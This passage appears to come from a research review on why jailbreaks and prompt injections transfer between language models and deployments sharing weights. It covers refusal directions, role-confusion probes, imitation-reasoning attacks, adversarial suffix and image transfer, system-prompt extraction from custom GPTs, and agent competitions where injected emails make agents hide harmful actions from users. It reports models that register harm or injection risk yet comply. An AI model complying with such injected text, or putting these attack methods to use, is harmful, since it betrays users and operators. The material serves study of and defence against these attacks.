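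Providers can make safety training affect more than the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and the resulting model was better at resisting several kinds of attack. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the safety training of current models as shallow. A month later, *SAVeR$^2$* reported a method for reasoning models whose effect on harmful requests lasts through the reasoning and the final answer, with little change on ordinary requests. Shallowness therefore seems to come from particular training methods rather than being unavoidable in language models. However, a large divergence shows only that training changed the later predictions, so a developer would still have to attack the model to find out whether it had become safer.

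### From one refusal direction to several

Activations make it possible to look for the decision to refuse before the model has produced any of its answer. An activation is a long list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties of the text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. They define it as a difference of average activations:

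r = (average of h(x) over harmful instructions) − (average of h(x) over harmless instructions)

h(x) is the activation at one layer, at one of the template tokens between the user's instruction x and the answer. The researchers used 128 instructions of each kind. Adding r to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

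Arditi and colleagues also examined one jailbreak, a string of apparently meaningless characters added to the end of a request, on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. Across 128 harmful requests, the string reduced the activations' similarity to r to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the network that contribute most to r had shifted their attention from the request to the string. The test covered only one string on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues warn that r might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

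Closer study has shown that refusal does not depend on a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found cones of directions that control refusal. A cone consists of all the sums λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, where the b's are directions at right angles to each other and the λ's are zero or positive, though not all zero. They also found refusal directions that work independently, so that changing the activations along one leaves the other's effect intact. A defence that protects only r could therefore leave other ways to switch refusal off.

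Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it worded the refusal. Suppressing the safety direction removed safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the time in categories such as incomplete requests. "One direction" is therefore a fair summary of what happens when researchers intervene on refusal, but a poor description of how the network represents it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that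 finding refusal in one place does not show that safety as a whole is a filter attached to an otherwise unchanged model.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues' doubt about what r represents was justified. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identifies a second direction, for harmfulness, at the last token of the user's instruction. The refusal direction appears in the template tokens that follow. To tell the two apart, the researchers took harmless instructions and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "no" to "certainly", but it generally still answered "no" when they pushed along the refusal direction, although the same push makes a model refuse an ordinary request.

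A model can therefore register that a request is harmful and comply anyway. Some jailbreaks cause this by lowering the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high. When the researchers used the harm signal in the model Qwen2 to detect jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B under three families of jailbreak. Asking the model to play a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Rewriting the request to sound innocent suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal high, and disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. The results for rewritten requests are hard to explain under the original theory, because the model complied even though the refusal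 direction was active.

The harm signal came back once the model began to answer. For the persona and rewriting attacks, the activations during the answer looked much like those for any harmful answer, while for the code attack the signal was weaker. But Qi and colleagues found that many models have had little training in stopping partway through an answer. Chua and colleagues trained the two models so that the harm and refusal signals rose together, both before and during the answer. Each model's average attack success over four jailbreaks was then less than a quarter of the released version's.

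### What different jailbreaks have in common

If jailbreaks of many kinds change a model in the same way, one defence might stop them all. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for such a common change in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they computed how far the jailbreak shifted the activations on average:

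v = average of [h(request with the jailbreak) − h(request alone)]

The shifts for different jailbreak types mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that Joad and colleagues call dissimilar. Calling the shifts similar is also defensible. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so 0.5 is far above chance. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and only a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The shifts therefore share a component, though most of each shift is specific to its jailbreak type. Part of what they share may be unrelated to safety, since almost any jailbreak makes the prompt longer and adds instructions.

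Ball and colleagues therefore tested whether the shared part matters. They reran jailbreaks that had already succeeded, subtracting from the model's activations a shift computed from one type of jailbreak, often not the type being tested. On average, between 0% and 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the model and the shift. When they subtracted a random vector of the same size, between 57% and 71% still worked, and some of those that seemed to fail had only produced broken text. Even the shift computed from jailbreaks made of meaningless character strings protected against jailbreaks in ordinary English.

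This is good evidence that one defence can cover several kinds of jailbreak, including kinds its designers did not use to build it, but weaker evidence that jailbreaks share a single mechanism. Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks work by making requests seem less harmful to the model. Most successful jailbreaks did lower the model's internal harmfulness signal, but the size of the drop did not clearly predict success. Chua and colleagues' three families of jailbreak suppress different signals, so a detector that measured only harmfulness in the prompt would miss two of them.

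A detector that also read the model's activations during the answer would do better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the harm signal is easy to read after the marker for the start of an assistant message is inserted partway through an answer, and that the signal becomes clearer further into the answer. The provider could run such a check for both the email assistant and the tutoring app, because they use the same weights. But any weakness in the shared part of the defence would then be in both products.

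### Role confusion

A harm signal is of little use against an email containing a request for the assistant to forward messages, because nothing in the request is harmful. The model has to track who wrote which text. Ye and colleagues used role probes, simple classifiers that predict a token's role from its activation, to measure how well models do this.

To train such a probe, Ye and colleagues put each passage of web text inside five different tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical, the probe could learn only what the tag did to the activations. A probe trained on real conversations could learn the style instead of the tag, since text with a user tag also tends to sound like a user. For every token, the probe outputs a probability for each role. "Userness", for example, is P(user | hₜ), where hₜ is the activation at token t.

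The researchers first applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with the correct tags and 83% without tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still scored 85%, and its userness was 2%. They also moved the users' text in 200 real conversations into tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a command that sounds like a user's. On four models, the average userness of that text was between 76% and 88%, and its score for the tool role never exceeded 20%. The probe had learned from tags alone but responded mainly to style, which suggests that the model represents "has this tag" and "sounds like this role" in much the same way.

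To test whether this matters for security, they added text to user messages or tool output that imitated the model's own reasoning. The text concluded that the model should comply. In a chat test with 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied 0% to 4% of the time with plain requests and standard jailbreaks. With the imitation reasoning, the three GPT-5 models complied 17% to 52% of the time, and o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models complied more than 80% of the time. Absurd reasons for complying worked about as well as plausible ones.

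The researchers then had another model rephrase the imitation to remove its characteristic style but keep the argument, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. Rephrasing might have changed other things, such as how forceful the text was, but the probe supports their explanation, since the inserted text's average score for the reasoning role also fell, from 79% to 29%.

The researchers tested ordinary prompt injection with an agent that had to summarise a web page. The page contained a command to upload a secret file. They kept the command's wording fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates, some of which claimed that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Userness predicted success even after the researchers controlled for the role each template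 claimed.

OpenAI has since moved on from the GPT-5 models to its GPT-6 series, and Qwen3, one of the four models they probed, has a successor in Qwen3.6. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work for the security company Operant AI, tried an adapted role probe on Qwen3.6 and Google's Gemma 4. They measured how often the probe scores a successful injection higher than a harmless text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, so role confusion still accompanies successful attacks on newer models. A method that measures how far the model's attention moves away from the original instruction did better, at 0.95 and 0.89.

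It is probably too simple to conclude, as Ye and colleagues do, that models fail to perceive roles rather than perceiving them and disobeying the hierarchy. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 steps at which a probe had detected an injection in Qwen3-8B's activations. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action. As with harmful requests, recognising the problem did not reliably stop the model from complying.

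### Whether a shared flaw removes the distinction

Imitation reasoning worked both in chat and through tool output, but Ye and colleagues do not conclude that jailbreaks and prompt injections are the same attack. They note that hijacking an agent is always prompt injection, but that chat jailbreaking is a broader category, and they study only the jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted role.

Many jailbreaks don't involve impersonating anyone. When a staff member at the retailer rewrites a harmful request as a scene in a novel, the text does come from the user. A model that perceived roles perfectly would label it correctly and would still have to refuse. With an encoded request, too, the difficulty is recognising the content rather than the author.

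*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which classifies injections by how attackers construct them, likewise holds that jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap but neither category contains the other. The flaw they share means only that improving models' role perception should reduce some attacks of both kinds.

### What deployments of the same weights inherit

Refusal directions, shallow safety training and role confusion all result from the values of the weights. The email assistant and the tutoring app have identical weights, so they should have the same weaknesses. The probability of an answer y can be written as

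P(y | s, x; θ)

where θ is the weights, s is everything the operator places in the token stream and x is the attacker's text. The two products share θ but differ in s. The same x can therefore produce different activations in each, and a jailbreak prompt that works in one might fail in the other even though the underlying weakness is present in both.

The system prompt s can matter a great deal, but its effect varies between models. Arditi and colleagues tested several models with the refusal direction disabled. Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of 159 harmful requests when it had its default system prompt and 79.9% when it had none. Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% with its prompt and 74.8% without it. Differences in the prompts' content did not fully explain the gap between the models. The operator's influence may also weaken as its prompt grows. Ye and colleagues found that their probe rated text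 as less like a system message the later it came in the stream, and that adding more system tags did not help. If the retailer's instructions are long, the rule about customer privacy may have less influence near the end than at the start.

Models that share a base model but not their post-training are a harder case, because post-training changes the weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that two copies of one base model, given the same safety training in a different order, complied with almost the same jailbreak prompts. The correlation was 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, though none of the models had more than a billion weights. If jailbreaks exploit weaknesses in the weights, they should carry over most often between deployments of identical weights, somewhat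 less often between different adaptations of one base model, and least often between models that share no pretraining.

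## Experiments across different base models

Jailbreaks sometimes work on models that share no weights, so one that works on two products built on the same base model might have worked on almost any model. Suppose 60% of the jailbreaks found on the email assistant also work on the tutoring app. If 55% of them also work on an unrelated company's model, the shared weights explain little of the transfer, but if only 5% do, the shared weights explain most of it. Chang and colleagues' separate pretraining runs allow this kind of comparison, though those models learned from the same data. Measured transfer between models from different makers ranges from zero to almost 100%.

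### Suffixes that moved from open to commercial models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported the first well-known case of automatically found jailbreaks transferring from open models to commercial ones. Their program searches for a suffix, a string of tokens added after a harmful request. It swaps tokens one at a time and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The program needs the model's weights to identify promising swaps, so outsiders cannot run it on a model like GPT-4.

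The researchers ran the search on two sizes of the open model Vicuna, using 25 harmful requests at once to find one suffix that would work for many. In another run, they added two sizes of a second open model, Guanaco. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Target | Request alone | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
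|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

People usually quote the last column, where the attacker gets up to four attempts at each request. Google's PaLM 2 also had eight chances to answer each prompt. Claude 2 almost always resisted, but Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter in its chat interface was blocking some requests before they reached the model.

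GPT-3.5 may have been the easiest target because Vicuna, the source model, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which came from GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggested this explanation and proposed testing it by training similar models on answers from Claude and GPT-4.

They also found that a longer search could make a suffix transfer less well. In the run with four source models, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the suffix was still improving slightly on the source models. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) likewise attributes poor transfer to overfitting, in which the sequence depends on details of the source model's weights that other models lack.

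### Where the suffixes failed

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. On average, suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco did not raise the rate of harmful answers on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or one version of Starling. Suffixes did not transfer between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in either direction, although the two are different sizes of the same release.

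The two studies are compatible because Zou and colleagues showed that transfer can happen, while Meade and colleagues asked whether it happens in most runs of the search and on most models. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. They also judged responses more strictly, using a safety classifier instead of a search for refusal phrases, and tested more varied requests, because 25 of the original ones contained the word "bomb".

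The choice of target models probably mattered most. The suffixes worked least well on models trained for safety with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to break, even though they refused most plain requests. At least two of these weaker models were built on the same base model as Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model, which resisted well. For this attack, a difference in post-training can therefore matter more than a shared base model.

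Some of the failures are weak evidence about transfer, because the suffix barely worked even on the model used to find it. Suffixes found on Llama 2 13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by an average of four percentage points. When the researchers searched on both sizes of Llama 2 together, two of the three suffixes produced no harmful answers from either. A suffix that fails on its source model will probably fail on others too, however similar they are.

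### Images that worked on only one model

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. An image-reading network turns the picture into numbers, and a connecting network converts those numbers into a form the language model can process alongside the text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues searched for images that would make such models comply with harmful requests, and tested the images on more than 40 open models (*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, 2024).

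The search succeeded on every model attacked, but an image found on one model did not work on any other, even when the two shared a language model or an image-reading network. Attacking eight models at once produced images that worked on all eight but not on any other model.

Schaeffer and colleagues got transfer only between near-identical models. They used four that had started from identical weights and differed only in how much extra image training data they had. A judge scored the models' answers on how harmful and helpful they were. A jailbreak image found using one model brought that model's score to about 87.5% and raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training of the attacked model also weakened the attack. An image found after one pass through the training data produced a score of only about 40% after three passes, compared with about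 30% without an attack.

When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight close relatives of a target model at once, the score on most targets rose nearly to the maximum. The attack never worked on a version trained in two stages instead of one, and they had no definition of "highly similar" that could have predicted this exception.

A shared language model is therefore not enough for an image attack to carry over. The email assistant and the tutoring app share all their weights, so an image that works on one could well work on the other. If two companies had each done their own image training on the same language model, an image that worked on one company's model would be less likely to work on the other's.

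### Why text carries over more easily

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the difference by where the attack enters the model. Their simplest case is a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes its output with weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

One network computes the output w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, so it produces the same outputs. If an attacker changes x, both outputs change equally, and the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ directly to each network's representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ.

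These two changes can be very different. If Q is a random rotation and the attacker has chosen the best δ for the first network, δ is as likely to hinder the attack on the second network as to help it. The size of its effect there averages about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, this is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts like δ, because each vision-language model has its own way of converting pictures into representations. In one test they replaced the words of a jailbreak with 80 optimised vectors fed straight into a language model. The vectors mostly had no effect on other models with the same number of dimensions. In another test they used 16 vision-language models from the suite that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. They searched for text suffixes by attacking two models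 at a time, and success on the other 14 ranged from 0% to 100%. There was some sign that the suffixes transferred better between models containing the same language model.

The proof covers less than the title suggests because it assumes that the two networks respond identically to every input, which guarantees that text attacks transfer. Models from different makers respond differently, and the proof cannot predict how often text attacks will transfer between them. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, adds that text enters through a shared tokeniser, the program that splits it into tokens. But makers often use different tokenisers, and some of Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on models that split text differently. It would be safer to say that every model receives the same characters.

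### Strength and similarity across 20 models

Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict transfer. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from each of the 20 models, or about two million responses in total. A prompt's strength is again the mean of its ten scores on a model, and its success is the highest of those scores. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1. Sampling only one response per prompt, as Meade and colleagues did, can easily miss such a jailbreak.

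To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the last token's activation at a layer about 80% of the way through the model. For each model, they linked every prompt to the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the number of links they share divided by the number that appear in either.

For example, four prompts might be about bread, cake, spreadsheets and programming, each with a link to one neighbour. In the first model, bread and cake link to each other, and so do spreadsheets and programming. The second model has the same links, except that spreadsheets link to cake. The models share three of the five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Two models with identical links would score 1, even if their activations had different numbers of dimensions.

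Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They counted a jailbreak as successful if its success score was at least 0.5. They measured prediction with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For each pair of models, they averaged the AUROCs from using each model as the source.

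Pairs of very similar models never had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so low similarity did not guarantee protection against jailbreak transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six of the 20 were that large, giving just 15 distinct pairs. The researchers used the layer that best predicted transfer, so the relationship may look somewhat stronger than it would with a layer chosen in advance.

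AUROC measures ranking, not the share of jailbreaks that transfer. If only 100 of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target, and these were the 100 strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1. The result therefore means that tests on one model predict well which jailbreaks will work on a very similar one, but not that most of them will.

At a talk Angell (2026) gave about the paper, an audience member raised another objection, that Llama before and after refusal training would represent prompts almost identically but refuse very differently. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible, but replied that finding a correlation using only harmless prompts made the result stronger. All 20 models had some safety training, so the study did not test such a pair. Meade and colleagues' results suggest the objection matters in practice, since models with the same base differed greatly in how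 well they resisted suffixes.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) first appeared in June 2025 as *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. The newer title makes a causal claim, and the evidence for it comes from an experiment in which the researchers deliberately changed how similar the models were.

### Making two models more alike

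Similar models often come from the same family, so a correlation cannot show whether similarity itself makes jailbreaks transfer. The researchers therefore used distillation to make a student model more like its teacher, in three pairs from different families:

- Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B.
- Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B.
- Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B.

Each student learned from its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests, because training on harmless answers alone would have destroyed its tendency to refuse. The teacher never received a harmful request during this training.

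Similarity between Gemma and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Each prompt has 100 links, so the number of neighbours the two models shared per prompt rose from about 44 to about 59. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few pairs of the original 20 models had a similarity above 0.5.

The researchers next took the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and measured their average success on the teacher. With the original 10,329 prompts, this average rose in all three pairs. Angell called the gains "a little bit marginal", though they were larger for the biggest pair.

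The training changed which prompts worked on the student, and so which ones the researchers counted. The prompts and the teachers stayed the same, so no prompt became more effective against a teacher in this test. For example, one public role-play jailbreak had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but was weak against Llama 3.1 8B. After learning from Llama, Qwen resisted it much better. An attacker using Qwen to test jailbreaks meant for Llama would now correctly discard it.

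The second test did produce better attacks. The researchers searched for new suffixes on each student before and after its training, then tried them on the teacher. Suffixes found after training always transferred better. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest models, almost 50% in relative terms for larger ones, and greater still for the largest.

This is good evidence that imitation makes attacks transfer better, which supports Zou and colleagues' explanation for Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but it is weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason. Imitation also changes a student's style and choice of words, and the rise in transfer did not closely follow the rise in similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer. Giving each student a different teacher and testing it against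 the original teacher would help separate the effects of similarity and extra training. Angell and colleagues also tried only three pairs and one way of searching for new attacks.

The method needs only harmless answers from the target, so a provider that watches for harmful requests might not notice an attack being prepared. Partly for this reason, Angell and colleagues recommend safety classifiers outside the model, which the provider can update separately.

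### Exact strings and general techniques

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from using "transfer" both for a technique that works on another model and for particular strings that do. Zou and colleagues ran their search directly on Llama 2 7B and found a suffix that worked on 84% of new requests. Meade and colleagues tested suffixes from Vicuna on the same model, and these did not raise the success rate. Some of that gap comes from differences in the requests and in how responses were judged, but the technique clearly could work on a model where particular strings failed.

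*Jailbreak steering generalization*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, found that adversarial suffixes worked only about 3% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A reader pointed out that the rate in Zou and colleagues' paper was more than 95%. The post's authors replied that they had reused existing suffixes and relied too much on the claim that suffixes transfer. When they optimised new ones for the model and the request, the results were in line with those of other effective jailbreaks.

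The distinction matters less for jailbreaks in ordinary language. Angell and colleagues found that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than jailbreaks that encode the request. They attribute this to shared representations of natural language across models, whereas encoded requests depend on quirks of a particular model. Models' ability to decode requests may explain part of the difference, since Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo often could not do so.

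In the February 2026 talk, Angell said that suffixes no longer work well on most models, and that the most successful attacks rewrite a request to appeal to a model's helpfulness, for example by claiming an educational purpose. An attacker who develops attacks on a small open model and then uses them on the email assistant might therefore do better with a persuasive rewrite than with a suffix. If the same rewrite also worked on the tutoring app, that would be only weak evidence that the two products share a model.

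## Tests of whole applications built on the same model

A researcher could test directly whether attacks carry over between two products with the same weights by collecting attacks that work on one, such as the email assistant, and trying them on the other, such as the tutoring app. Few published studies do this. Most tests of whole applications either put different models into one application or measure each application separately, without checking whether an attack that works on one also works on another.

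### One model in different surroundings

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) has the closest design. It tested one small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts and tried the same 2,622 attack prompts under each. Another model wrote the system prompts to resemble real products. Some contained safety rules, and others set a persona, an output format or a specialist subject. These results can be used to calculate what share of the attacks that succeed under one system prompt also succeed under another. That is the figure needed for the email assistant and the tutoring app, although the test varied only the system prompt, and real products also differ in their tools and filters.

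Even the wording of a single rule can greatly change how often attacks succeed. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools) that held a secret, such as an access token, and read text that an attacker controlled. Under the original confidentiality policy, 31.9% of attacks got the secret out. When the researchers added a clause forbidding disclosure "in any form", none did. When the policy listed specific forbidden behaviours without that clause, 48.8% succeeded. Two retailers renting the same model could therefore get very different results from system prompts that look equally careful.

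Agents also differ in their framework, the program that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that operate computers, found that the same model's safety varied substantially between frameworks, and attributes this to differences in system prompts, permissions and tool handling. *ClawSafety* (2026) found the same for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the framework's effect depended on how the attack arrived and which profession the agent served. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a 750-task study by Yin and colleagues in which an agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

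A more elaborate framework does not necessarily remove a weakness. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tests agents that operate Android phones while an attacker controls some of what appears on the screen. The researchers first used a simple framework, so they reran the model Qwen3.5 in one with separate components for planning, acting, checking results and taking notes. The attack succeeded fully or partly in 67 (52.3%) of the 128 tasks they could score. They caution that a framework requiring users to confirm important actions might do better.

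None of these figures measures the transfer rate between frameworks. If half of all attacks succeed in each of two frameworks, the successful attacks could be the same in both or entirely different.

### Commercial applications and custom GPTs

The first tests of commercial products date from 2023 and used models that are now long outdated. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried known injection prompts on ten applications, including chatbots, writing assistants and code generators, and had partial success on only two. (They are a different team from Liu, Jia and colleagues, who formally defined prompt injection.)

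The applications' protection was mostly accidental. One product, which helps people weigh decisions, rephrased the injected command and then analysed its pros and cons. Others displayed only output in a fixed format, or cut off responses that took too long. An attack could fail in such an application even if the model followed the injected command.

Liu and colleagues then wrote a program that inferred each application's purpose from its documentation and replies, wrote an injection to suit it, and revised the injection after each failure. The injections worked on 31 of 36 applications, including eight of the original ten. Ten vendors, including the note-taking company Notion, confirmed the problem. Once an injection worked, the program kept the part tailored to the application and changed only the attacker's goal, for example from revealing the system prompt to writing spam. Three of the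 five applications on which the injections failed used specialised models. The 36 applications did not all use the same model, so the study cannot show how much a shared model helps an attacker.

Custom GPTs come closer to holding the model constant. These are versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI's customers make by adding their own instructions, files and tools. Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tested 216 of them, with up to three attempts at each. They extracted the system prompt from 210, and they obtained files the creators had uploaded from all 24 GPTs where they tried. Extracting a system prompt breaks the operator's rule rather than the provider's content rules, so this attack is more like getting the retailer's assistant to write a cover letter than asking for a dangerous recipe.

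In the same study, Yu and colleagues put a popular defensive instruction into two custom GPTs, one with a tool for running program code and one without. Four experts had ten attempts at each. All four extracted the system prompt from the GPT that could run code, but only one extracted it from the other. Yu and colleagues write that the experts got past the defence in every case, but the three failures appear in their results table.

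Larger studies have since confirmed that system prompts leak. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) found that 92.9% of custom GPTs were vulnerable to system prompt leakage. They cite work by Zhang and colleagues that found the same weakness in nearly 90% of more than 7,000 custom GPTs. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues give their sample as 14,904 custom GPTs, but their results for the separate categories add up to only about 4,650.

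Ogundoyin and colleagues sent the same seven prompts to every custom GPT they tested and to eight of OpenAI's own models, including ChatGPT-4, so their study is also close to a large test of jailbreak transfer between deployments.

| What the prompt tried to obtain | Share of custom GPTs on which it worked | Worked on ChatGPT-4 itself |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions, through a nostalgic role-play | 96.5% | Yes |
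| The system prompt | 92.9% | No |
| A phishing email | 91.2% | No |
| A message to trick an employee into logging in to a fake site | 80.1% | No |
| Malicious code, through a fictional character | 69.5% | Yes |
| Piracy websites, through reverse psychology | 51.4% | No |
| A persona that ignores all restrictions | 6.0% | Yes |

The role-play carried over to almost all custom GPTs. The persona prompt worked on ChatGPT-4 but did not carry over as widely. The phishing request failed on all eight OpenAI models but succeeded on nine in ten custom GPTs. Testing the plain model would have predicted neither result well. The operator's instructions are one likely reason, since the prompt for malicious code worked on 88.3% of custom GPTs for programming but only 39.1% of those for making images.

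The custom GPTs may not all have been running the same model, which could also explain some of the mismatch. The researchers asked 135 very resistant or very vulnerable ones which model they were running. Eleven declined to answer and the other 124 named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, but a chatbot can be wrong about its own model. Each row of the table also describes only one exact prompt, so a different persona prompt might have done much better than 6%.

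### Two public competitions

People who adapt their attacks can expose more weaknesses than a fixed list of prompts. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition sponsored by several leading developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Nearly 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, each with its own system prompt, tools and forbidden outcome. One was a medical clerk that must not disclose other patients' records, and another was a calendar assistant that attackers tried to trick into deleting a user's events. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes. Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model, on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

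Each model appeared in many deployments, so the results provide some evidence about whether attacks transfer between deployments with identical weights. One participant's template, which needed only a new request inserted each time, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It succeeded in 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A single template could therefore defeat about half the products built on one model, but this one was unusually versatile. Most attacks were closely tailored to one scenario and one model.

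The automated judges also accepted some attempts that had not really broken the rule. In one scenario, the agent was not allowed to use French, and a participant passed by having it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times.

The organisers also replayed attacks found on one model against the others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work widely. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to have similar weaknesses. This agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks transfer more predictably between similar models, although a developer's models may share training methods and data as well as a base model.

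A second competition focused on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. For example, an email might make an assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

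The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others, keeping each attack in its original scenario. Four of the sources show the pattern.

| Model on which the attacks were found | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | Not a transfer | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
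| GPT-5 | 163 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

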